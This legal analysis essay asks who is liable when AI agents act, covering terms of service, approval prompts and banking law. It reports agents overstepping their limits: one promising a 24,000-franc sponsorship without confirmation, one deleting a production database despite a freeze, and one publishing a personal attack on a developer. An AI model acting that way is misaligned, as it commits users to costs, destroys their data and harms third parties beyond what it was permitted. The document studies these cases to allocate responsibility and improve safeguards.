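- **Pure tool use.** The human controls every step, as with a calculator or a search engine. Ordinary law on defective products and missing warnings applies.
- **Collaborative planning.** A human may set the goal and let the agent choose the means, as Heyneman did. Yao compares this with hiring an independent contractor. Or the AI may give advice that a human carries out, as in *Mata v. Avianca*, where lawyers filed a brief citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao compares those lawyers with professionals who rely on a consultant and have a duty to check the advice.
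- **Autonomous drift.** The agent changes its goals or acts without checking with the user, and the user has endorsed no plan that includes the harmful step. Yao's example, based on lawsuits against the company Character Technologies, is a companion chatbot that gradually starts to encourage self-harm although nobody asked it to.

Yao analyzes autonomous drift using the law about employees who leave their duties. An employer remains liable for an accident during a detour, such as a courier's stop for coffee, but not during what lawyers call a frolic, such as taking the van to another city for the weekend. Yao argues that the user is similarly not liable when an agent drifts, and that the developer should face strict product liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, for a design that allowed the drift.

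The categories apply to individual steps, so one incident can involve more than one category. To classify a step, courts would use the log to answer the four questions about goal, connection, permission and high-risk boundaries. If the goal came from a human and the step was connected to it but unauthorized, the contractor comparison applies. The frolic comparison applies if nothing in the log connects the step to the goal, or if the agent adopted a new final aim that it never presented to the user. A high-risk step requires confirmation in either case, but the risk does not determine the category.

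### The four questions applied to Davos

1. **Had a human set an overall goal?** Yes. Heyneman wanted a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and the intent record is enough to establish that.

2. **Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect the goal to the sponsorship?** Probably. Contacting people around an event, negotiating with them and sponsoring something in return for access is a recognizable, if expensive, way into a conference. The log could still show otherwise. If the agent had stopped seeking access for Heyneman and begun to pursue publicity for a company, it would have substituted a new goal.

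3. **Was the step within the agent's declared scope and permissions?** The agent could evidently send messages and negotiate, but this does not mean it had permission to promise money. Yao's view is that a general request for access should not authorize a five-figure commitment. The answer would change if Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket power to make contracts or payments.

4. **Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation?** Yes. The agent made a legally significant commitment to a third party while its user was asleep.

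Based on these answers, the sponsorship falls under collaborative planning. It was an unauthorized means to an authorized goal, so Yao would apply the contractor comparison and ask whether Heyneman had controlled the means or knowingly approved them. He apparently had done neither, so the developer, the deployer or the tool provider could be at fault for letting the agent agree to payment terms without a spending cap, limits on its authority or a confirmation step.

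The third question is harder to answer from a log than it looks, because an agent can have the technical access to do something without legal permission to do it. Anyone who can send an email can promise 24,000 francs. A spending limit on Heyneman's card would not have stopped the agent, and neither would AP2, because the agent promised a payment without making one. A court has to interpret the instruction, not just read a list of enabled tools, to judge whether the agent had permission to make that promise.

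### The organizer's claim is in contract

The framework is a poor fit for the organizer's claim for 24,000 francs, because that is a contract claim and the contractor comparison comes from tort law. If an independent roofer carelessly drops a tile on a passer-by, the homeowner who hired the roofer is generally not liable. That rule does not determine whether a contractor can make agreements on a client's behalf, and many can. For example, a lawyer can settle a case and an auctioneer can sell a painting, even though the client does not control how either of them works. Heyneman could therefore show that he had no control over how the agent worked and still owe the organizer money.

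Yao blurs this distinction by saying that the developer or deployer should be liable when an agent chooses means that are "tortious, financially binding, or otherwise high-risk". Yao also lists scope of authorization among the doctrines that apply to Davos, which is the better starting point for the organizer's claim. A court would ask whether Heyneman did anything to make the agent look authorized. Connecting it to his own email account might be enough if the businessman reasonably thought he was corresponding with Heyneman. If the businessman knew he was negotiating with software in the middle of the night, he had more reason to request confirmation. Swiss law may well govern the agreement, so the American rules only indicate how such a dispute might go.

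Yao's analysis is more useful in a later dispute between Heyneman and the developer. If Heyneman had to pay the organizer, the missing confirmation step would support a claim that the developer should reimburse him, and his narrow instruction would help to show that he had not chosen the expense. But under the "economic loss rule", American product liability law generally does not compensate a purely financial loss, without injury or damage to other property, so the buyer usually has to rely on the contract with the seller. Heyneman's claim could then depend on the developer's terms of service, which Yao does not consider when allocating fault.

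The comparison with a frolic is also strained. An employee on a frolic has purposes of their own, and the victim can sue that employee, but software has no purposes of its own and no assets. An agent that badly misunderstands its task also looks more like an incompetent employee, for whose mistakes the employer is liable, than like an employee on a frolic. There is a good case for making developers liable for drift, since they can build in checks that users cannot, but that case rests on who can prevent the harm rather than on employment law.

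### Replit and Shambaugh under the same questions

Lemkin had set the goal of building an application. If the log showed that the agent deleted the database while trying to fix an error, the deletion would be a terrible means to that goal, and Yao would use the contractor comparison. If nothing connected the deletion to the goal, the agent had drifted. Either way, the freeze shows that Lemkin had not permitted the deletion, and the agent acted without confirmation. The intent record is much stronger evidence for the user here than in Davos.

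The freeze does not settle whether Lemkin was also careless, for example in letting an experimental agent work on live data. It was a typed instruction that left the agent technically able to change the database. A control outside the model that blocked all changes would have been far more reliable. Masad's plan to separate the databases suggests that a safer design was feasible. American rules of evidence generally prevent a claimant from using a later fix to prove that the original product was defective, but the claimant may use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that.

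Yao divides the Shambaugh incident into stages. The first, in which the operator gave the agent its broad assignment, was collaborative planning. The interaction shifted towards drift when the agent turned criticism of its code into a personal attack, which the operator's specific instructions did not call for. Publication then raised the design question of whether an agent should be able to publish damaging claims about someone without human review. Yao would make the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether the operator ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer could still bear the main liability if the system had no review step.

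An operator who sets up open-source software often does much of the deployer's work, such as configuring the agent, choosing its accounts and deciding how often it runs, so Yao's two candidates for liability may partly be the same person. The operator could argue that the agent exceeded its assignment, since permission to blog does not include permission to defame anyone. The personality file weakens that argument, because a hostile article is more foreseeable if the operator has encouraged the agent to push back. California's AB 316 would also prevent the operator from using the agent's autonomy as a defense in itself.

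Evidence in such a case would be scattered, and Yao expects it to include configuration files, scheduled tasks, comments, drafts, publication times and records of changes between models. The operator's instructions alone would not fully show what was delegated, and Shambaugh had no part in them.

### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao proposes that an agent's developer should have to build four safeguards into it. Before any high-risk action, the agent must describe what it plans to do and get the user's confirmation. When it gives important advice, it must show its sources and how uncertain it is. During a long task, it must periodically check that its work still serves the user's goals. The developer or deployer must also keep logs that reveal tampering, or risk an adverse inference.

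Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already have part of this, since they can require approval for actions such as running commands or accessing the network. Yao points out that these controls address technical risk, but a technically trivial action may carry the legal risk. In Davos, approval to use email might have covered both the first polite inquiry and the message that promised 24,000 francs. One permission at setup offers even less protection when an agent runs for weeks.

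Yao argues that judges and juries could apply the standard without expertise in machine learning, by checking the code, logs and interface for the required features. They could establish whether a confirmation step exists, but would find it harder to tell whether it appears at the right moments. To catch the sponsorship, the software would have to recognize that a friendly sentence in an email amounted to a binding promise, and its error rate would then matter. A step that appeared before every email would avoid this problem but would soon annoy users, and Yao accepts that people may become used to such prompts. The standard would probably have improved the outcome in all three incidents, though courts would still need expert evidence in close cases.

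### Amazon's refusal and the user's permission

An agent can follow its instructions exactly and still use a system whose owner has refused it access. Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an AI assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had broken an earlier agreement to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the companies had agreed on terms, and had disguised Comet as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and California's equivalent.

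Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case, Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit decided that a platform could revoke a third party's access even if users had willingly shared their login details. The court compared the platform to a bank, which can turn away someone carrying a shotgun even if a friend has lent them the key to a safe deposit box. A user's permission covers the user's own account but does not oblige the platform to let a particular third party onto its computers.

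District Judge Maxine Chesney accepted this kind of argument in March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). Her preliminary injunction would have barred Comet's assistant from customers' accounts while the case continued. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), the Ninth Circuit paused the order on 17 March, before it took effect.

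On 4 August a panel of the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out the technical facts behind the decision. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site, but only the user's computer communicates directly with Amazon's. By contrast, Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook's platform. The panel concluded that the user, with the assistant's help, had accessed Amazon's computers and that Perplexity had not, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either statute.

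*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". As with the Restatement, treating the agent as a tool made its action the user's. Here a user's instruction did help the developer, Perplexity, because it supported the conclusion that someone else had performed the legally important act. But the instruction alone was not sufficient. The result might have been different if the same request had gone to an agent that contacted Amazon directly from Perplexity's servers, or to one over which Perplexity had more control. The panel also expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort.

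The panel read the CFAA narrowly partly because it worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. But it added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the decision alongside McCarthy, asks whether Amazon might now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He also expects courts to examine more closely what providers do to help, and sees a risk of inconsistent results because nobody knows how much help makes the provider the legally relevant actor. The Software & Information Industry Association, in a brief supporting Amazon's request for a rehearing, similarly argued that the ruling makes it very uncertain when an agent's operator must answer for what the agent does, according to MLex's summary in *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity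 AI* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit left the August ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, so the lawsuit continues. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The accusation could also affect the hacking claims if it undermines the panel's account of how the assistant reaches Amazon's servers.

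Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, the evening before. According to Constantin, Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords. People who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that access by an unauthorized agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". A user's recorded instruction to shop on Amazon could help Perplexity argue that the user accessed the site, but it could also help Amazon argue that the user broke its terms.

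## Terms of service and approval prompts

Amazon relied on conditions of use that its customers had accepted. Companies that sell agents have similar terms, which cover responsibility for what the agent does. If a user complains that an agent sent the wrong file, the company will probably respond that the user accepted the terms at sign-up and clicked to approve the step.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic make the user responsible for

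OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, have a section on the company's personal agents, called "dots", and its other agentic features. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates these clauses to 30 September. The clauses make users responsible for the actions the agents take "on your behalf". Users must also give clear instructions, set appropriate limits and review what the agent does. If the agent buys something, the user is responsible for the transaction and must promptly raise any error with the bank or payment provider, which may have its own terms.

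The words "on your behalf" are ambiguous. A user in Heyneman's position could argue that an agent told to arrange meetings was not acting on his behalf when it promised 24,000 francs, and his best evidence would be the original instruction. Courts often interpret unclear standard terms against the company that drafted them.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, in force since October 2025, make the user responsible for "all Actions", meaning the steps that Anthropic's services take for the user based on the user's input. The user also acknowledges that actions may not "operate as you intended". An intent record showing that the agent misread its instructions would therefore prove something the user had already accepted might happen.

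Anthropic repeats the point for Claude in Chrome, which lets Claude operate a web browser. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* states that users remain responsible for all browser actions taken on their behalf, including purchases. But the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases among the actions Claude may not take, whatever permissions the user has given. Read together, the two pages leave the user responsible for a purchase that could happen only if Anthropic's safeguard failed.

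Both companies also limit what an individual can recover. The figures for OpenAI come from OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Losses excluded | Indirect losses, such as lost profits or data | All damages, direct or indirect |
| Maximum liability | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater |
| Who must cover outsiders' claims | Businesses and organizations | Every user |

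For someone who pays $20 a month, the liability cap is $240 at OpenAI and $120 at Anthropic. Either amount would cover less than a tenth of $3,000 of flights booked for the wrong weekend. Both companies acknowledge that some of these limits may not apply where the law forbids them.

The last row matters most when an agent harms someone who never accepted any terms, such as the colleague whose passport leaked in the Lisbon example. The colleague can still sue the developer, but under Anthropic's indemnity clause, the company could then ask the user to pay the damages and legal fees. The user would have a defense, because courts often refuse to apply such a clause to a company's own negligence unless the clause clearly covers it.

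Loyal Agents' *Express disclaimer* compared consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok in April 2026. It found that all four shifted risk to the user and none expressly accepted a duty of loyalty. A human representative who can bind a principal owes that principal loyalty and care, so these users take on a principal's burdens without being promised the usual protections.

OpenAI's terms also require arbitration for most disputes unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account. A private arbitrator would decide what the user's instruction meant, and the ruling would give later users little guidance. Individual claims in small claims court are exempt, and many losses caused by shopping agents would be small enough to qualify.

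### What the user sees before approving a step

In ChatGPT, an approval card describes the app involved and the proposed action. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the user's options include denying the action, allowing it once, allowing it along with future low-risk actions, and, for some personal accounts, always allowing supported actions. The last two options also permit future actions that no card has described yet.

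Claude in Chrome has three modes. Under "Manually approve", Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow it once, allow all actions on that website or refuse. Under "Automatically approve", software screens each action and interrupts the user only when it flags one. "Skip all approvals" removes both the prompts and the screening. An older version of the side panel also shows a plan of the websites Claude will visit and the approach it will take before work begins. The newer panel shows no plan and defaults to automatic approval.

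When automatic mode is the default, there may be no click approving the step that caused the harm, and a user who never opened the menu did not choose the mode either. Yao would reduce a developer's liability when a user *knowingly* switches on an autonomous mode. A default setting is weak evidence that the user did so, even if the company announced it clearly.

Even when a prompt appears, the user may learn little from it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in production systems show a raw command on a single line. Less common kinds of approval come with more detail, such as a preview of changes to a file or an outline of a plan. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains,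 which could include code that deletes the user's files.

### When a click forms a contract

A person who signs a contract without reading it is normally bound by it. American courts apply the same idea to website terms, as long as the site gives reasonable notice of them and the user does something that clearly signals agreement.

In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people had downloaded free software by clicking a "Download" button. A reference to the license terms appeared further down the page, visible only if they scrolled. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit refused to enforce the arbitration clause in those terms because a reasonably prudent user would not have known the terms existed.

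*Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022) concerned websites that offered rewards such as gift cards. The sites placed a sentence in which the user agreed to the terms in tiny gray type near a large green "Continue" button. The Ninth Circuit found that the notice was too inconspicuous and that users had not clearly assented, because nothing told them that pressing "Continue" meant agreeing. The court suggested simply telling users that clicking the button would count as agreement.

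The same court applied this strictly in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), a dispute over a trial subscription to gym classes. One screen had a notice that users agreed to the terms by "signing up", but its button was labelled "Continue". Another had a statement of agreement near a button labelled "Redeem now". A divided panel found no unambiguous assent on any of the screens. Two months later, in *Godun v. JustAnswer*, the Ninth Circuit again declined to enforce terms because of how the site presented them. Other courts can be more lenient. In *Dhruva v. CuriosityStream* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that a streaming service's registration page had given reasonable notice.

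OpenAI cannot prove that a user agreed to its terms just by pointing to the sentence in them that says using the service means accepting them. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies*, from July 2025, similarly states that all users of the agent have agreed to its terms. A court will look at the screen a particular user saw, so the company needs to know how that screen looked when the user saw it. Requiring the user to tick a box next to the words "I agree" would probably satisfy even the *Chabolla* court.

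Changes to terms after a user signs up are harder to enforce. Someone who joined ChatGPT in 2024 accepted terms that did not mention dots. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that a telephone customer was not bound by new terms that the company had only posted on its website. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice, by email or inside the product, of changes that materially harm users. For an early user, the outcome of a dispute may depend on whether that notice arrived and what the user did afterwards.

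An agent can also click "I agree" on someone else's website. In *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, Rida (2025) argues under European law that only a person can consent, and that the user is bound only within the authority given to the agent, subject to apparent authority. American courts would have to decide such cases with a test designed for people looking at a page. Small gray type does not hide terms from software that reads a page's underlying text. If courts treated the agent like a human representative, they might attribute what it read to the user, who could then be bound by terms that would not have bound a human visitor.

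### What a valid agreement cannot do

A court can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term even if the user accepted it through a perfectly designed tick box. In California, whose law governs OpenAI's consumer terms, a term is unconscionable only if there is some unfairness both in how the contract was made, such as pressure or surprise, and in its content. The more there is of one, the less a court needs of the other. A consumer who cannot negotiate can usually show a little unfairness in how the contract was made. A low cap on damages is harder to challenge. California courts generally enforce caps on liability for ordinary breach of contract, and a company that charges little for its service can argue that it could not afford to insure every purchase.

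Courts also limit waivers of liability for negligence. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court rejected a form in which a patient released a hospital from liability for careless treatment. The court looked for features such as an essential service, a provider in a strong bargaining position and no option to pay more for protection. Courts have been more willing to enforce releases for voluntary recreation. AI agents fall between these cases. They aren't yet essential for most people, but they fit the *Tunkl* factor on paying for protection well, since Loyal Agents found that paid consumer plans did not materially change how the companies allocated risk.

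Terms of service protect a developer less when its conduct is worse. The California Supreme Court held in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) that a release generally cannot cover future gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), it held that a contract cannot even limit a company's damages for willful injury. If a developer's internal tests had shown an agent repeatedly emailing private documents to strangers, and the developer had released it unchanged, the user could argue that the developer was grossly negligent. The test results would then matter much more than the terms.

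Section 18 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), another influential summary from the American Law Institute, is the clearest limit on disclaimers for physical injury. Under it, disclaimers, waivers and similar contract terms "do not bar or reduce" an otherwise valid claim against the seller of a new product for harm to persons. Suppose a user with a peanut allergy tells an agent to avoid peanuts, but the agent orders a sauce that contains them and describes the sauce as safe. If the user is hospitalized and can prove a design defect, Anthropic's clause disclaiming strict liability should not defeat the claim.

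The user would first have to convince the court that an AI agent is a product. A federal judge in Florida allowed product claims about the design of a chatbot app to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), but the question is far from settled. Section 18 also does not help someone who has only lost money, as in the vacation and Davos examples, and the economic loss rule usually limits that user to contract claims, where the caps apply. The European Union's new product liability rules prohibit such exclusions more broadly.

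### One approval and three different acts

Accepting terms of service, authorizing a task and knowingly accepting a risk are separate acts, and the law has a different test for each. People often say that a user "agreed" without specifying which of these the user did.

In a variation on the Lisbon trip example, the agent showed the user a card before the upload that read "Send passports.pdf to the booking site?" and offered the options "Deny", "Allow once" and "Always allow". The user chose "Allow once". The site later leaked the file, and a thief used it to take out loans in the names of both the user and the colleague.

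| Act | What the company would have to show | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting terms | Reasonable notice and clear assent at sign-up, whether or not the user read anything | The terms may cap the user's own claim |
| Authorizing the task | That the user's answer reasonably conveyed permission for this step | The agent had permission to send this file to this site |
| Accepting the risk | That the user knew of the danger, understood it and chose it freely | Not established by this card |

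By clicking "Allow once", the user authorized the upload but did not accept any terms, because the card did not mention any. The user cannot plausibly claim that the agent sent the file without permission, even if they never opened it to see whose passports it contained. The plural in the file name suggested that it held more than one passport, and a court might find the user somewhat careless for missing this.

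Carelessness is still different from accepting a risk. A person cannot knowingly accept a danger they are unaware of, and the card did not mention a second person's passport or a doubtful website. The card could instead have said, "This file contains two passports, one of them not yours. We could not verify this site. Send only your own?" A user who read that and sent both passports would find it hard to deny knowing about the risk.

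Even then, the developer might be liable. In *express* assumption of risk, a person agrees by contract to give up a claim, which can defeat the claim completely, within the limits on waivers described above. In *implied* assumption of risk, a person knowingly goes ahead with something dangerous. Under comparative fault, most states treat an unreasonable decision to face a known danger as a share of the fault, which reduces the user's compensation without eliminating it. Certain inherent risks, such as being tackled in football, are an exception because the defendant may owe no duty to prevent them. The upload of someone else's passport would be hard to classify as an inherent risk of booking a flight.

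An "Always allow" option would also complicate authorization. Choosing it might establish permission for an upload to another site next month that no approval prompt has described, but it would be much weaker evidence that the user understood the risk of that upload.

### How many people read terms and warnings

People rarely read online contracts. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand people shopping for software opened the license agreement, and most of those spent too little time on it to have read more than a small part. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. The terms required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students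 missed that clause.

These results make it unreasonable to infer from a sign-up click that the user knew an agent might misbehave. They do not undermine the contracts, because the rules on notice and assent do not depend on people reading the terms.

Permission screens are shorter than terms of service, but people still miss much of their content. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that 17% of participants in a laboratory study paid attention to permissions when installing an Android app. In a related survey, only 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. In a 2018 study by Vance and colleagues, people who saw permission warnings on their phones over three weeks heeded them less over time. The decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing, which suggests it was partly due to habituation, a reduced response to something familiar.

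### How often people approve what agents ask

The largest recent figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its permission prompts. Most requests are probably harmless, so that rate alone does not prove inattention. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

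Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with automated screening, so it had an interest in showing that approval prompts work poorly. The testers were also working on other people's projects, which may have made them less careful. More than four in five approved the dangerous command even near the start, so fatigue cannot fully explain the approvals. They may not have understood the command, or may have expected the software to be safe.

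If Anthropic argued in court that a user had made an informed choice by approving a destructive command, the user's lawyer could cite the company's own finding that most people approve such commands. The finding would also help show that Anthropic could foresee the error, which matters to whether the prompt was an adequate safeguard.

Many users stop answering prompts altogether. New users of Claude Code automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to a February 2026 Anthropic study cited in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Growing trust may explain some of this increase, and that trust may be justified for users who check the finished work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval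 contributed to 80 of the incidents, and prompts that did not explain a command's effect contributed to 31. Incident reports overrepresent failures, so these numbers do not measure the risk per session.

People without software training approve unwanted actions too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved each action individually, another relied on automated review, and a third group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

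Participants who set rules for the agent blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than those who decided on each action individually, although the rules were meant to give users firmer control. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until the agent was already working. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

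In a real dispute, each of those 133 approvals would be an intent record in the developer's favor. The original request did not cover the action, but the participant later approved it, and a principal can always extend a representative's authority. The records would accurately show that the participant gave permission, but not whether they had noticed that the action went beyond the task or had assumed the agent needed it.

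For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about such decisions. They found that practitioners' scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended, and not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. The same advice would help a court interpret a long list of approvals.

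### When a prompt can inform a choice

An approved plan is better evidence of what a user wanted than an approved command. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans probably reflected a preference for a different technical approach rather than concern about safety, but the users had evidently considered them.

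Yan's results support the same conclusion. The group that set rules included about 35 people and faced 245 excessive actions, of which it blocked roughly 40%. Those who approved each action individually must then have blocked about 60%, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. The two studies differ in many respects, including that Yan used only 18 prompts, which described everyday actions in plain language. Excessive actions were also unusually common in Yan's simulation, which may have kept people more alert than they would be with an agent that errs once in a thousand steps.

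The timing of confirmations also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmations at selected points within a long task with a single confirmation at the end. Its 48 participants finished 13.54% faster with the intermediate checks, and 81% preferred them. An early check can catch a wrong city before the agent books a hotel there. The experiment did not measure whether people understood legal or financial risks.

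Older evidence from web browsers supports the case for serious, specific warnings. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. People clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, but no more than about a quarter of either browser's malware and phishing warnings, which described a recognizable threat.

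For the passport upload, the more specific approval prompt would often prevent the leak if it appeared just before the file left the user's computer. A developer that wants to rely on such prompts has to use them rarely, so it must choose which steps require approval. If it doesn't ask about the step that causes the harm, the user's approvals of other steps are no defense.

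## Citi's terms for AI agents and federal payment law

A bank's online agreement can also make the user pay for an agent's mistake. In November 2026 Citi updated its agreement to caution customers against using outside AI agents on its website and app, and to make customers responsible for what those agents do on their behalf, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). A South Korean news report, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), adds that if a customer gave such an agent access, Citi will treat everything it does as the customer's own act and hold the customer responsible for losses from a hack. Federal law already leaves customers with some of these losses and forbids banks from shifting others to them, so the new terms probably change less than they appear to.

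### What the banks changed

An earlier version of the agreement, Citibank's *Terms & Conditions*, already barred customers from letting anyone else use their login codes. Citi could treat any instruction entered with the right codes like a signed letter from the customer. Its records were conclusive evidence of account activity unless there was substantial evidence to the contrary. The agreement treated a correct password as a kind of intent record, although a password proves only that some person or program knew it.

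PNC and Citizens also changed their terms, and Wells Fargo's changes were due to take effect on 24 November, according to 송. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) describes the banks' message as a warning that customers are on their own if an agent makes a mistake or is hacked.

Several banks had already decided to keep outside agents from moving money. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab announced this within one week in October. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, adds Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley to the list. The details come mostly from Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*.

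| Institution | Policy on outside agents |
|---|---|
| Citi | May not log in or carry out transactions |
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocked at least until the bank has built its own protective tools |
| Bank of America | Restricted while the bank works out who is liable for payments an AI authorizes |
| Charles Schwab | May not move money; Schwab blocks Meta's Muse dozens of times a week |

Customers can still let some companies read their account data through open banking, an official connection that doesn't require sharing a password. But many people give the agent their login instead. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that major banks have detected agents they never vetted inside customers' accounts. A ban doesn't keep every agent out, because an agent that logs in with the customer's password can look much like the customer. The liability terms cover the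 agents that get in.

### When a transfer counts as unauthorized

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the rules that implement it, protect consumers who pay electronically from a bank account. They cover debit cards and most online transfers, but not business accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the regulation and an official commentary on it.

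A transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. But if the consumer "furnished" someone with a card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. According to the commentary, a consumer who gives a relative or co-worker access and authority to make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority. Someone who lends a brother a debit card and PIN to withdraw $40 therefore has no claim against the bank if he withdraws $400.

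In a lawsuit over a customer's liability, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorized. If it was unauthorized, how much the customer can lose depends on how quickly they report it:

- A customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning that a card or code was lost or stolen pays at most $50.
- A customer who takes longer can lose up to $500, but anything above the first $50 must come from later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented.
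- If an unauthorized transfer appears on a statement and the customer does not report it within 60 days after the bank sends the statement, there is no cap on losses from transfers after the 60 days that the bank shows a report would have prevented.

A customer's carelessness does not raise these limits. Under the commentary, even a customer who writes the PIN on the debit card has the same protection if a thief uses it. The Act also invalidates any contract term that waives a consumer's rights under it. Therefore, neither Citi's clause on conclusive records nor a tick box, however well designed, can relieve the bank of its burden of proof.

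### An agent told to compare prices sends $2,000

Suppose a user is moving house and asks an agent to compare prices from three moving companies. The user gives the agent the login to a checking account so it can see what the user can afford. The agent picks a company and sends it a $2,000 deposit. The user notices that evening and calls the bank the next morning. The company refuses to refund the money.

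If the transfer counts as unauthorized, the user loses at most $50 and the bank bears the remaining $1,950. If it counts as authorized, the user loses the full $2,000. The user could still claim against the agent's provider, but if a court enforced the liability caps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, someone who pays $20 a month would still lose at least $1,760.

A later report would not necessarily cost the user more. If the user waited ten days and no more money left the account, the maximum would still be $50, because an earlier report could not have stopped the payment already made. If the agent sent another $2,000 on day five, after the two business days had passed, the formula would give $50 plus $2,000, which the second tier caps at $500. These tiers suit a stolen password better than an agent that disobeys instructions, because the two business days start when the customer learns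 of a loss or theft.

The bank has two good arguments that this transfer was authorized. It can argue that the agent is a tool, so the user initiated the payment, much as the Ninth Circuit concluded that Perplexity's users were the ones who accessed Amazon. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, and software is neither. The bank can also argue that the agent's provider is the person who made the transfer, in which case the exception applies because the user furnished the login. Under either argument, the user loses $2,000, and Citi's new terms add little to what the bank could already argue.

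The user's best reply is that they gave the agent access only to look. The commentary's example concerns someone who exceeded their authority to make transfers, whereas this agent never had any. The Act's text helps the user less, because the exception depends on whether the user furnished the means of access and does not mention why the user did so. A court that wanted to protect consumers could read the exception narrowly, but a user can't rely on that.

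A transfer also counts as unauthorized only if the user doesn't benefit from it. If the user lets the moving company do the job, the payment is no longer unauthorized, whatever the agent's instructions were.

### When a criminal takes over the agent

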